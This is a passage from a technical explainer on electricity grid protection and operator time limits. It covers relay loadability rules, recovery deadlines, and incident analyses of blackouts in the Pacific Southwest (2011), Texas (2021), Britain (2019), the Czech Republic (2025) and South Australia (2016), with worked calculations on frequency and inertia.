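Conditions on a line can be worse than the test conditions. NERC took the test voltage and angle from observations on 14 August, and its 2005 paper notes that some lines run with a lag of 45 degrees. A circular relay set exactly to the 113-ohm limit still tolerates about 1,410 A if the voltage falls to 80 percent, as it did when one of the Ohio lines tripped. If the voltage stays at 85 percent but the lag grows to 45 degrees, the relay trips at about 1,120 A, only 12 percent above the rating. NERC leaves the engineer to add a margin for such conditions.

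The limit also depends on the rating people assign to the line. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of total power flow, while neighbouring grid organisations used an emergency rating of 1,076. The current that was 120 percent of FirstEnergy's rating was about 146 percent of theirs. A relay that met the 150 percent criterion would probably have kept the line in service under either rating, but with very little margin under the lower one.

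A relay meant to protect a transformer from overload must let the transformer run for at least 15 minutes at 150 percent of its nameplate rating, or at 115 percent of its highest emergency rating if that is greater. The owner can instead base tripping on temperature, provided that the relay does not trip until the oil reaches at least 100°C or the hottest part of the winding reaches at least 140°C. The danger of acting sooner became clear again in the 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout, when overload relays disconnected transformers in under a minute.

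### The cost in backup protection

A relay that tolerates more load may miss more faults. To make the zone 3 relay at A comply on the 2,000 A line, an engineer could shrink its circle from 150 ohms to about 98. The far end of line B–C is 120 ohms away, so the relay would miss faults on more than a third of that line. If the breaker at B stuck during one of those faults, the relay at A would not clear the fault.

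FERC originally wanted to set a maximum reach for all such backup relays. NERC and many utilities objected that less backup would mean more uncleared faults, and that no single limit could suit every grid. FERC dropped the idea. It agreed with the utilities' trade association that owners must install local breaker failure protection wherever remote backup cannot both cover a failed breaker and meet PRC-023.

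Engineers can often avoid this trade-off by changing the shape of the zone instead of its size. Digital relays can exclude the region of the diagram where loads lie, a function called load encroachment. The relay at A then keeps its full 150-ohm reach at 85 degrees, the angle typical of faults. NERC recommended putting the edge of the excluded region at 35 to 45 degrees, because with an edge at 30 degrees, a lag of 31 or 32 degrees could make the relay trip well below 150 percent of the rating.

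Load encroachment's main drawback is that the relay may miss faults in which current arcs through the air, because the arc's resistance moves the reading towards the excluded region. In NERC's example, the relay could still detect arcs of up to 43.8 ohms at its weakest point. An arc that the breakers cleared quickly would have about 2.1 ohms of resistance. A 30-mile-per-hour wind stretching the arc for a full second would raise that to about 10.5 ohms, and current from the other end of the line could make it look like 21. This leaves a comfortable margin on medium and long lines. Short lines rarely need the function, because their relays don't have to reach far enough to respond to load.

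Relays at the two ends of a line can also exchange signals, so that neither trips unless both detect a fault on the line. Ordinary load flows in at one end and out at the other, which normally prevents both relays from tripping. Extreme conditions can still trip them. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, told FERC that communication-based relays tripped on 14 August 2003 because the lines consumed so much reactive power that both ends measured what looked like a fault between them. Communication links can also fail, and utilities told FERC that problems with them had caused a major disturbance in the Midwest in September 2007.

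Some utilities questioned whether keeping lines in service is always safer in their comments on a related FERC proposal to phase out relays that trip during power swings (temporary oscillations in the flow between parts of the grid). The PSEG Companies suggested that the 2003 blackout may have stopped only because lines tripped. The Task Force found that the cascade was contained once the Northeast had separated from the rest of the grid. However, that separation came after 16:10:38, when the system was already unstable. The zone 3 trips in Ohio had begun almost five minutes earlier, when the system was still stable.

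E.ON, another utility, warned that an overloaded line can sag below its safe height. PRC-023 does not fully address this objection. Because the 150 percent criterion includes a margin above the approximate 15-minute rating, the current on a line can exceed what the line can safely carry for 15 minutes and still not trip its distance relay. The operator then has less than 15 minutes to act, and if nobody does, the line may stay in service until it sags into something and causes a real fault.

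## How long do grid rules give operators to restore a secure state?

A well-chosen relay setting can keep an overloaded line in service for 15 minutes. Grid rules also limit how long operators may leave the whole grid in a state where one more failure could start a cascade. Most of these deadlines are tens of minutes, which is reasonable only if another major failure is unlikely in that time.

### What the rules require

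In North America, the strictest transmission deadline applies when the grid exceeds an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL), a limit on flow or voltage beyond which a failure could set off a cascade or split the grid. Each IROL has its own time limit for returning within it, at most 30 minutes, based on how quickly the risk to the wider grid becomes unacceptable.

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, whose current version took effect in April 2024, prohibits operators from exceeding an IROL continuously for longer than its time limit. That time is counted from when the flow crosses the IROL, even if nobody has noticed. Operators must also start a prepared plan when they find that they have exceeded a limit, and must assess the grid's security at least every 30 minutes. They can normally see from meters at once that a known limit has been exceeded. But an unexpected outage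 can create a danger for which nobody has calculated a limit, and if only the periodic assessment detects it, half an hour may already have passed.

Another standard, NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, usually called BAL-002, covers lost generation. An area that suddenly loses a large power source has 15 minutes from when the output begins to fall to bring its area control error back to zero, or back to its earlier value if the area was already short. It then has 90 more minutes to restore its reserves to a level that covers the largest single loss it could face. A further loss in that period restarts the clock, so an area that lost a plant every 100 minutes could in principle go all day without rebuilding its reserves and still comply.

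The EU's 2017 regulation on running transmission grids also allows 15 minutes for correcting an imbalance, which leaves an operator who needs manual reserve only 2.5 minutes to order it. The regulation sets no equivalent of the 30-minute cap for transmission lines. Operators may go without N-1 security for as long as they need to prepare and carry out a remedy, but they may overload equipment only as far, and for as long, as it can withstand without damage.

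| Duty | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| North America: return within an IROL | Flow or voltage crosses the limit | Set for each limit, at most 30 minutes |
| North America: recover area control error | Output begins to fall | 15 minutes |
| North America: rebuild reserves | The 15-minute recovery period ends | 90 minutes |
| Europe: correct an imbalance | The imbalance occurs | 15 minutes |
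| Europe: restore N-1 security | A failure removes it | As long as the remedy takes, within equipment ratings |
| Europe: recharge batteries that provide primary reserve | The alert state ends | 2 hours |

### Inherited numbers

The 15-minute limit in BAL-002 is a relaxed version of an older rule, not the result of a calculation. According to NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015), the older North American rules required area control error to start recovering within one minute of a loss and to reach zero within ten. In 1996 the industry dropped the one-minute test, extended the ten-minute limit to 15 and relaxed the target. An area that was 100 MW short before losing an 800 MW unit now only has to return to 100 MW short, although that shortfall still pulls the frequency down.

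The engineers who redrafted the standard considered the 15-minute recovery requirement a "legacy" rule without a sound technical basis. An area could comply by recovering in the fifteenth minute and then fall short again in the sixteenth. They also described a June 2012 event in which an area lost 800 MW. In the thirteenth minute, a regional coordinator ordered it to disconnect 120 MW of customers, although frequency was acceptable and no line was in trouble. The area's own error was still negative, but the group of areas it shared reserves with had already recovered. The drafters preferred to judge an area by its effect on frequency, using a rule that allows 30 minutes. Such teams draw heavily on the companies that must comply, which gives them a reason to prefer looser rules, but their objection about the sixteenth minute is still correct.

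The 30-minute cap on IROLs also came from earlier practice. Utilities followed it voluntarily before the 2003 blackout, and it became enforceable in 2007 with the rest of NERC's first mandatory standards. It has a rough physical basis, because conductors and transformers heat up over minutes, but instability develops much faster. When NERC (2008) asked regional coordinators about their methods, those in the western grid reported allowing 30 minutes for overheating problems but only 20 for stability problems.

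### May operators exceed a limit before anything has failed?

FERC noticed in 2006 that operators interpreted the 30-minute rule in two incompatible ways. Some thought they could let the flow exceed the limit during normal operation as long as they brought it back within 30 minutes. Others thought the flow could exceed the limit only after a failure, and that they then had 30 minutes to recover.

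The strict reading protects against one more failure than the lenient one. For example, with both of the parallel 1,000 MW lines from the explanation of N-1 security working, an operator following the lenient reading might run 1,100 MW through the pair, so losing either line could start a cascade. An operator following the strict reading would never run more than 1,000 MW through the pair. If one line fails, the other can carry the load, and only a second failure in the next half hour is dangerous.

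FERC ordered a survey, and NERC collected a year of reports from the coordinators in the United States, ending in August 2008:

| | No failure beforehand | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Times a coordinator exceeded an IROL | 76 | 29 |
| Average duration | 3 min 27 s | 9 min 25 s |
| Longest | 15 min 35 s | 29 min 46 s |
| Average peak excess | 20 MW | 131 MW |
| Largest excess | 211 MW | 542 MW |

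Drifting was therefore common but brief. Multiplying the counts by the average durations gives about 4.4 hours of drifting in the year and 4.6 hours of exposure after failures, so drifting roughly doubled the time that some part of the country spent beyond an IROL. The danger rose by less, because in 68 percent of the drifting cases the coordinator had set its limit below the true one as a safety margin, and an excess of 20 MW may well have fallen within that margin.

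The current rule applies equally before and after a failure and allows short drifts over the limit, but organisations still don't agree on how to apply it. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 of the 17 organisations that coordinate reliability in North America. Some act immediately when a flow exceeds an IROL, while others do not. Together they had established about 99 IROLs, but one organisation accounted for 44 of them and five had none. Some use terms such as "SOL Plus" and "Serious SOL" for conditions that others would call an IROL, and the reviewers suspected they did this to avoid the stricter rules for IROLs.

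One participant asked the reviewers whether a coordinator that has exceeded an IROL in midwinter should cut off customers to meet the 30-minute deadline, even though the steps it has already taken will solve the problem in 40 minutes.

### How likely is a second failure?

The answer depends on the chance that something else fails during the extra ten minutes. Suppose a grid has 500 important lines, transformers and generators, and each fails once in two years. That makes 250 failures a year, or one every 35 hours. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one more within t hours of the first is

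P = 1 − e^(−250 · t / 8,766)

where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. For half an hour, P is about 1.4 percent, and for eight hours it is about 20 percent.

With 250 first failures a year, a second follows within 30 minutes about 3.5 times a year. If operators took eight hours to restore security, a second failure would come before they finished about 50 times a year. Most pairs of failures do no harm, because the two elements are far apart or lightly loaded. If one pair in a hundred could start a cascade, the 30-minute deadline would reduce the expected rate from one cascade every two years to one every 28 years. The main benefit of the deadlines is that they shorten the vulnerable period after a failure, so the next independent failure usually comes after security is restored.

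On the same figures, waiting 40 minutes instead of 30 adds about half a percentage point to the chance of a second failure, and only a small part of that added risk would lead to a cascade. Cutting off customers in freezing weather would do certain harm to avoid a very small risk. But this estimate depends on failures being independent, which is least plausible on a freezing night.

Failures cluster for several reasons. When a line fails, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which become hotter and more likely to fail. Weather affects many elements at once. If a storm or cold spell makes every element 20 times more likely to fail, the chance of a second failure within 30 minutes rises from 1.4 to about 25 percent, higher than the chance over eight hours on a calm day. Elements may also share a hidden defect. In Ohio in 2003, trees that FirstEnergy had left untrimmed disabled a second line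 about 26 minutes after the first, so a crew that took the full 30 minutes allowed would have been too late.

One of NERC's examples shows how hard this is to act on. On a very cold morning in February 2011, an area lost several generating units totaling 1,050 MW, and 38 minutes after the latest of those failures it lost another 350 MW. The operator disconnected 300 MW of customers to rebuild the reserves. The drafters doubted this was necessary, because frequency never fell below 59.91 Hz on the 60 Hz grid. But frequency measures only the present balance of supply and demand and can't be used to predict the next breakdown. When units keep failing, another loss is most likely and reserves are most valuable.

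BAL-002 largely waives its 15-minute deadline in such cases. An area is exempt if its losses over the combined 105 minutes add up to more than its largest single loss. It is also exempt during a declared energy emergency if it has used up its reserves and given its coordinator a recovery plan with a target time. NERC counted 90 events larger than an area's largest single loss from 2006 to 2011, or about 15 a year across the continent. The exemptions avoid pointless disconnections, but they also mean the fixed deadline applies mainly to the isolated failures that operators can handle most easily.

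### Eleven minutes in the Pacific Southwest

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a technician at a substation in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment. The resulting arc caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line carrying about 1,400 MW towards San Diego. Relays correctly disconnected the line in 43 milliseconds. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico had no electricity.

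The line had been carrying only 78 percent of its approved limit, so according to that limit the grid could survive losing it. But when it was lost, some of its power moved onto a 92 kV network belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility east of San Diego. The operators who calculated the regional limits had left that network out of their studies because of its low voltage. The load on two of the utility's transformers immediately rose to 130 percent of their normal rating.

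The transformers had an emergency rating of 110 percent, the load they could carry for a limited time while operators found a remedy. The utility had set their overload relays to trip at 127 percent. At a load of 115 percent, the relays would not have started and operators could have worked on the problem. When the load reached 130 percent, the relays started timing at once and disconnected both transformers in less than 40 seconds. A setting of 150 percent, the figure in PRC-023, would have kept the relays from starting, but the utility did not have to apply that rule to these transformers.

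A third transformer then took up the load and tripped just under four minutes later. Its relay had been mistakenly set to 207 percent instead of 120, and at the intended setting it would have tripped almost immediately. The utility's plan for losing the first two transformers was to start gas turbines, the quickest of which needed about ten minutes to reach full output. The turbines were too slow for either relay setting, and anyone could have worked this out in advance by comparing their start-up time with the time before the third transformer would trip.

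The power that could no longer reach San Diego from the east now came from the north, over a group of lines known as Path 44. The California grid operator saw that the flow had risen above the path's approved limit of 2,500 MW and believed it had 30 minutes to correct this. Seven minutes into the disturbance, it ordered a 50 MW generator to start, which would take 20 minutes. A minute later it called for more units, the quickest of which needed ten minutes.

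An automatic scheme would disconnect Path 44 if the current stayed above 8,000 amperes, or about 3,100 MW. No control room operator was monitoring that threshold, and nobody had studied what would happen if the scheme acted. When another line failed at 15:37:55, the current rose to 8,400 amperes. A second automatic scheme, meant to protect a transformer that was carrying only 38 percent of its rating, then disconnected more than 400 MW of generation south of the path, which raised the current to about 9,500 amperes. At 15:38:21 the first scheme disconnected Path 44 and cut San Diego off.

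San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW of customers in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. Disconnecting them might not have been enough, because 240 MW is about 620 amperes by the path's conversion. That would have lowered the current just before separation from about 8,700 amperes to roughly 8,080, still slightly too high. Shedding more load, or the same amount together with a better-designed transformer scheme, would probably have kept San Diego connected. In a simulation, investigators found that the city would likely have stayed connected if the second scheme had opened only its line and left the generators running.

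A 30-minute deadline could not have helped here, because the cascade began within 40 seconds. The time limit for this failure should have been practically zero, so operators needed to make the grid secure before the line failed. They had a chance to do so. Forty-four minutes earlier, the Imperial utility's software had calculated that losing one of the two transformers would push the other past its trip point. The operator did not have the results on screen, and the software's alarm made no sound. In another simulation, shifting 600 MW of generation from Arizona to near San Diego before the failure kept the transformers at 111 percent, well below their trip setting.

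### Nine minutes in Texas

Texas runs its own grid, with only small links to its neighbours, so it has to correct a shortage almost entirely by itself. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold was disabling power stations and the gas supply that fed many of them. At about 1:20 a.m., ERCOT, the grid operator, declared its highest emergency level and ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW of demand. Generators failed faster than the utilities cut demand, and at 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz.

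When the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, it started a timer. Under the Texas rules, generators must stay connected for at least nine minutes when frequency is between 58.4 and 59.4 Hz. After that, their relays may disconnect them, because running too slowly can damage turbine blades. If many generators had disconnected together, the frequency would have collapsed and the whole state could have lost power. Restarting the grid might have taken weeks.

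ERCOT ordered several more rounds of disconnections, bringing the total to 10,500 MW within an hour of the first order. The frequency fell as low as 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which relays would have started disconnecting customers automatically. It rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, a little less than half of the nine minutes.

Operators in Texas succeeded in four minutes, although eleven had not been enough in the Pacific Southwest in 2011. In Texas, one company could see the whole problem in a single number, and everyone in the control room knew the remedy. The emergency had begun more than an hour before the timer started, and the first disconnections were already under way. The operators therefore needed little time for diagnosis and had most of the window to carry out the remedy. In the Pacific Southwest, several organisations each saw part of the grid,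 and the people who could have acted on the decisive threshold could not see it.

The disconnections could prevent a collapse but not restore a secure state. They eventually reached 20,000 MW and continued for almost three days, because the offline power stations could not return until they had thawed or received fuel.

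## What does automatic load shedding do, and how did it perform in Britain on 9 August 2019?

Under-frequency load shedding is the last automatic defence against a collapse in grid frequency. Relays in local substations measure the frequency and, when it falls to a preset value, open the breakers that supply whole districts. The frequency stops falling if demand drops to match the remaining generation. In February 2021 Texas came within a few thousandths of a hertz of triggering this defence.

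### Blocks, thresholds and delays

A relay that measures only frequency can't determine how much generation the grid has lost. If too few customers are disconnected, the frequency keeps falling, but disconnecting too many leaves a surplus of generation that pushes the frequency too high and can make more power stations disconnect. Engineers therefore split demand into blocks and set each block to disconnect at a lower frequency than the one before, so a deeper fall disconnects more customers.

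*GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) describes Britain's nine-stage scheme. It was published by E3C, a committee of government, regulator and industry that plans for energy emergencies. In England and Wales the first stage disconnects 5 percent of demand at 48.8 Hz, the second another 5 percent at 48.75 Hz and the third 10 percent at 48.7 Hz. Scottish networks start disconnecting demand at 48.6 or 48.5 Hz. An EU regulation of 2017 sets the range for continental Europe. NERC sets no common thresholds for North America, but it requires each region to have a scheme that can cope with a shortage of up to 25 percent of demand.

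| | England and Wales | Continental Europe | Texas, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency | 50 Hz | 50 Hz | 60 Hz |
| First block | 5 percent at 48.8 Hz | At least 5 percent at 49.0 Hz | 5 percent at 59.3 Hz |
| Last threshold | 47.8 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 58.5 Hz |
| Number of stages | 9 | At least 6 | 3 |
| Total demand covered | 60 percent | About 50 percent | 25 percent |

Each stage needs time to act, because the relay has to confirm its measurement and the breaker has to open. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016) allows 150 milliseconds. With six thresholds spaced 0.2 Hz apart, the stages act one at a time only if the frequency falls more slowly than

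0.2 / 0.15 ≈ 1.3 Hz per second

If frequency falls faster, the second block of demand disconnects before the first disconnection has had any effect. Closer thresholds make this more likely, but the last blocks also disconnect sooner. In 2007 Britain raised its last threshold from 47.0 to 47.8 Hz because engineers feared that the lower stages would act too late in an extreme event.

### Small generators that disconnect themselves

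By 2018 Britain had about 25,000 MW of distributed generation, meaning solar farms, wind turbines and small gas plants connected to local networks. These generators carry a safety device called loss-of-mains protection. If a fault cuts a village off from the grid while its solar farm keeps running, the lines stay live, but repair crews may think they are dead. The device therefore shuts the generator down when it detects signs that it has been cut off.

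In 2019 many generators relied on one of two signs to detect that they had been cut off from the main grid. One was a fast change in frequency. An isolated village has very little inertia, so its frequency changes quickly, and older devices tripped when the rate of change passed 0.125 Hz per second. The other sign was vector shift, a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, typically of 6 degrees or more. Both signs can also appear while a generator is still connected to the grid. A lightning strike on a transmission line can shift the voltage wave over a wide area, and the loss of a few power stations can move the frequency of the whole country faster than 0.125 Hz per second, in which case the devices disconnect generation when the grid is already short of it.

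### The first 76 seconds

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Demand was about 29,000 MW. The system operator, National Grid ESO, held automatic reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the largest single loss it had to cover. Relays cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, and the line went back into service about 20 seconds later. A strike on a line in Northumberland two minutes earlier had caused no loss of power.

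This time two large stations failed almost simultaneously. At the Hornsea offshore wind farm, the turbine controllers reacted wrongly to the voltage disturbance, and output fell from 799 to 62 MW in about a tenth of a second. At the Little Barford gas plant, three sensors gave conflicting readings of the steam turbine's speed, and the control system shut the turbine down. The table combines the timeline in National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) with the losses in British energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

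| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | Relays clear the fault | None | 50.0 Hz |
| About 1 s | Hornsea loses 737 MW, Little Barford's steam turbine 244 MW, and vector shift trips 150 MW of small generators | 1,131 MW | Falling |
| Just after | Rate-of-change protection trips at least 350 MW more | About 1,500 MW | Falling |
| 25 s | Reserves stop the fall | About 1,500 MW | 49.1 Hz |
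| 45 s | Frequency levels off, with a gradual loss of about 100 MW that nobody could trace | About 1,600 MW | 49.2 Hz |
| 58 s | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips, losing 210 MW | About 1,800 MW | Falling |
| Soon after | Small generators trip at 49 Hz, a net loss of about 200 MW | At least 1,990 MW | 49.0 Hz |
| 76 s | Load shedding begins | | 48.8 Hz |

The reserves had delivered about 900 MW after 30 seconds, but the grid had lost about 1,500 MW. Motors presumably covered much of the difference by slowing down and drawing less power. The frequency might have held if Little Barford had lost only its steam turbine. But without that turbine, the plant's steam could only go through a bypass system, where the pressure rose until a safety system shut down one of the two gas turbines.

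The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz within 18 seconds of that second loss. That was too fast for disconnecting customers by hand, which would have taken San Diego's utility two minutes, so relays had to do it.

Load shedding brought the frequency back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds, and the second stage, set only 0.05 Hz lower, did not operate. About 1.15 million customers lost power.

### Did the grid hold enough reserve?

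National Grid ESO argued that it had met the security standard, which did not require it to cover two large stations failing together. It could point to 1 July, when an undersea link from Belgium failed while carrying 1,000 MW, with similar demand and inertia, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz.

Ofgem found no breach that caused the power cut, but found that the grid had been vulnerable to a single fault elsewhere. A group of power stations near Saltend, in Yorkshire, was exporting 969 MW over one pair of circuits. Operators had lowered the group's output to that level so that losing it would not trigger the rate-of-change protection on small generators. However, a fault on those circuits would also have tripped nearby generators through vector shift protection. That combined loss would have triggered the rate-of-change protection, bringing the total loss to at least 1,600 MW.

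Something similar happened on 9 August. By National Grid ESO's estimate of inertia that afternoon, losing 981 MW at the two large stations alone would have lowered the frequency at about 0.117 Hz per second, just below the trigger. The 150 MW lost to vector shift raised the rate to about 0.135 Hz per second. These are averages for the whole grid, and local rates differ, but they show how little margin there was. National Grid ESO's policy was to allow for vector-shift losses only when the risk was higher, such as during lightning, or when doing so was cheap. The reserve did not cover them that afternoon, although more than 2,000 lightning strikes hit mainland Britain in the two hours before 17:00.

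Some reserve was also not delivered. Ofgem found that providers due to respond within 10 seconds delivered 17 percent less than required, while National Grid ESO put the shortfall at 11 percent of the reserve it could check. Even full delivery would have added less than 200 MW, and Ofgem did not think it would have prevented the disconnections.

### Where the layers worked against each other

The reserves could not make up for the power lost when small generators disconnected. Ofgem estimated that 1,300 to 1,500 MW of distributed generation disconnected during the event, possibly more than the 1,378 MW lost at the two large stations. Some of it tripped at 49 Hz, before load shedding began. Generators should stay connected at frequencies below those at which customers lose supply, because each generator that trips first increases the number of customers who must be disconnected. Since 2010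 the rules had allowed generators above 5 MW to use a limit of 47 Hz, but some owners may never have changed the old setting.

Load shedding also removed generation. The local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW. Ofgem inferred that roughly 550 MW of distributed generation was lost at the same time. A district whose customers use 10 MW while its solar farms produce 6 MW takes only 4 MW from the grid, so disconnecting it frees only 4 MW. E3C thought that the scheme had most likely disconnected these generators, but acknowledged that the estimate depended on modelling. Some of the disconnected plants were under contract to supply reserves.

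The first stage also disconnected less demand than its nominal 5 percent. Ofgem put the average at 4 percent. The shortfall arose mainly because some relays, within their permitted tolerance, needed a slightly lower frequency to operate. It didn't matter in the end, but the first stage gave so little relief that one more generator failing a few seconds earlier would probably have triggered the second.

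### Reconnecting the customers

People acted once the relays had stopped the fall in frequency. At Little Barford, staff shut down the second gas turbine by hand because the steam pressure was still rising. This protected the plant but removed another 187 MW from the grid nine seconds after shedding began. Operators in the national control room ordered 1,240 MW of extra power, and the frequency returned to 50 Hz at 16:57:15, less than five minutes after the lightning strike.

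Operators then had to decide when to reconnect customers. Restoring 892 MW of demand at once has nearly the same effect as losing a large power station, so the control room first needed its reserves back. It gave permission network by network between 16:58 and 17:16, and the last customers had power by 17:37. Two networks owned by UK Power Networks reconnected customers without permission because of how they had configured their systems. National Grid ESO's figures show that one of them, in eastern England, finished by 16:56, before the frequency had returned to normal. The reconnected demand was too small to cause harm, but a larger early reconnection could have triggered shedding again.

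The railways took far longer to recover than the grid. Two classes of train in the London area shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although their specification required them to run for short periods at 48.5 Hz. National Grid ESO counted about 60 such trains. Drivers restarted about half with a ten-minute reboot, but the others stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop, because new software prevented drivers from resetting them. Ofgem counted only 29 stranded trains, 22 of which needed a technician. The trains blocked the lines into King's Cross and St Pancras, and operators cancelled 371 services. The trains had shut down in seconds, but the design left the reset to people who might be an hour away. An oil refinery that was shut down by its own safety systems took several weeks to resume full operation.

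### Reforms up to 2026

Hornsea's owner installed a software update the day after the power cut, which it had planned for the following week to deal with a related problem. Little Barford's owner adjusted the plant's tolerances, and the train manufacturer prepared software to let drivers reset the trains. The owners of the two stations each paid £4.5 million into a fund for energy consumers, and the two networks that had reconnected customers early paid £1.5 million between them.

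The most important change was to loss-of-mains protection. A programme to replace the old settings had started shortly before the power cut, and after their investigations Ofgem and E3C both asked for it to go faster. With the new settings, the protection ignores vector shift and trips only if the frequency changes faster than 1 Hz per second for half a second. On 9 August the frequency fell at about a seventh of that rate. Ofgem and E3C also called for a fundamental review of load shedding, including the effect of generators inside the disconnected districts.

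The rule changes of 2026 concern the layers that act before and after automatic shedding. Ofgem (2026) approved a protocol, in force from 13 August, for rotating the disconnections that operators order during a shortage. It also revised the terms for companies that sell fast reserves, with changes taking effect in July 2026 and January 2027. However, according to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026), it rejected a proposed scale of penalties for providers that miss their availability targets. Those penalties were one possible way to improve reliability. NESO, National Grid ESO's successor, has proposed in *GC0185* to let power stations offer a faster service in place of the reserve they are required to provide.

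### The Czech collapse of 4 July 2025

Britain's relays faced a shortage that was small compared with the demand still connected, while relays in the Czech Republic faced a shortage of about 1,800 MW in an area using roughly 2,300 MW.

At 11:51:08 a conductor broke and relays disconnected a 400 kV line. Calculations made just before the failure had shown the grid to be N-1 secure, predicting that losing this line would load a parallel 220 kV line to 98 percent of its rating. Within a minute the actual load was 126 percent. The ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), by specialists from European grid operators and regulators, reports that the grid had lost between 340 and 440 MW of generation in that minute, partly from a large coal unit with a faulty valve and partly from small plants on local networks.

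Operators had eight and a half minutes and could not find a remedy. Many small plants sent them no live data, so they could not tell which generators had failed. Reconfiguring the network did not help enough, and they judged that changing power station output would take too long. At 11:59:44, with the 220 kV line at about 143 percent, an operator disconnected it to prevent permanent damage. Three seconds later, protective relays opened the last two links, and the area became an island that had to rely on its own generation.

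The frequency then fell at up to 3.5 Hz per second, about 26 times as fast as in Britain. It crossed all six load-shedding thresholds within 300 milliseconds and reached the point of automatic disconnection 140 milliseconds after the last one. A relay that took the full 150 milliseconds allowed would have opened the last breaker too late. Faster relays would not have saved the island, though, because the scheme shed only 766 MW, according to the local network companies, which left a gap of more than 1,000 MW. Even shedding the full 50 percent of load in the European design would have left the island several hundred megawatts short. ENTSO-E also blamed the size of the imbalance when it announced the panel's final report in June 2026.

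The island collapsed within 780 milliseconds, and the Czech grid as a whole lost 28 percent of its demand. Neighbouring countries were not noticeably affected. Three coal units kept running on their own internal load, which helped the restoration, but it took until 17:35 to restore power to all customers. In Britain, where the grid had stayed in one piece, restoring power to all customers took 45 minutes.

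Load shedding does not correct high voltage, which was the danger in the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025. ENTSO-E attributed that blackout partly to gaps in voltage control.

The Czech response deals mainly with what happens before an island forms. oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* (2026) reports that the expert panel recommended more use of preventive measures, a review of protection settings at some generators and joint training for operators. ERÚ's *Pracovní skupina k vyhodnocení výpadku elektřiny ze dne 04.07.2025* (2026), the final report of a working group under the Czech energy regulator, describes preparations to change the protection settings of older small generators, which took a programme of several years in Britain. An independent review for the group also recommended that N-1 studies cover the seconds after a failure as well as the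 settled state that follows. The study done before the Czech failure had assumed that the generators would stay connected through those seconds.

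## How does lower inertia shorten the time available?

The Czech island lost most of its supply at once, so almost no defence could have acted in time. A much smaller loss can also make frequency fall too fast for the automatic defences if the grid has few heavy machines spinning. By the swing equation, the initial rate of fall is the lost power times the normal frequency, divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines.

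Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1,000 MW while its machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s):

1,000 × 50 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.125 Hz per second

If nothing responded, frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts in England and Wales, in 9.6 seconds. With 100 GW·s of inertia, it would fall twice as fast and reach 48.8 Hz in 4.8 seconds. The table also shows a loss of 1,800 MW, roughly what Britain lost on 14 March 2025 when three generating units failed almost together.

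| Stored energy | 1,000 MW loss: rate, time to 48.8 Hz | 1,800 MW loss: rate, time to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GW·s | 0.125 Hz/s, 9.6 s | 0.225 Hz/s, 5.3 s |
| 140 GW·s (Britain's original minimum) | 0.18 Hz/s, 6.7 s | 0.32 Hz/s, 3.7 s |
| 120 GW·s (the next minimum) | 0.21 Hz/s, 5.8 s | 0.38 Hz/s, 3.2 s |
| 102 GW·s (the minimum approved in 2026) | 0.25 Hz/s, 4.9 s | 0.44 Hz/s, 2.7 s |

In that time, as the frequency falls from 50 to 48.8 Hz, the machines release only about 5 percent of their stored energy, which for 200 GW·s is less than 3 megawatt-hours. One large battery site holds many times that, so the difficulty in replacing inertia is delivering the energy soon enough.

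### Which layers lose the time?

No operator ever acted inside this window, because disconnecting customers by hand takes minutes. Lower inertia reduces the margin of the automatic layers instead.

Suppose that reserves rise evenly from zero to cover the whole 1,000 MW loss after 10 seconds. On average they leave half the loss uncovered during those 10 seconds, a shortfall of 5,000 megawatt-seconds. With 200 GW·s stored, frequency stops falling at about 49.4 Hz. With 100 GW·s, it falls to 48.75 Hz, and relays start disconnecting customers. Motors slowing down would help a little in both cases. A battery that started responding 0.55 seconds after the loss and reached 1,000 MW at one second would hold the 100 GW·s grid at about 49.8 Hz.

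People still control the outcome, but they have to do it hours or months before a disturbance. They decide how much inertia to keep running, how fast the reserves must be and how large a single loss to risk, as Britain's operators did in 2019 when they limited the output of the power stations near Saltend.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

One example is South Australia, where a storm with tornadoes brought down transmission towers and the resulting faults caused a series of voltage dips. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, found that nine wind farms cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Their protection allowed only a limited number of dips in a short period, a setting that AEMO had not known about. The link to the neighbouring state of Victoria made up for the missing power until its own protection disconnected it less than a second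 later.

The state then lacked about 900 MW of supply, nearly half its demand, and its machines stored only about 3 GW·s. The formula gives a fall of 7.5 Hz per second, and the recorded rate was more than 6. At 6 Hz per second, frequency drops from 49 to 47 Hz in a third of a second. The load-shedding relays could not disconnect enough demand in that time, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

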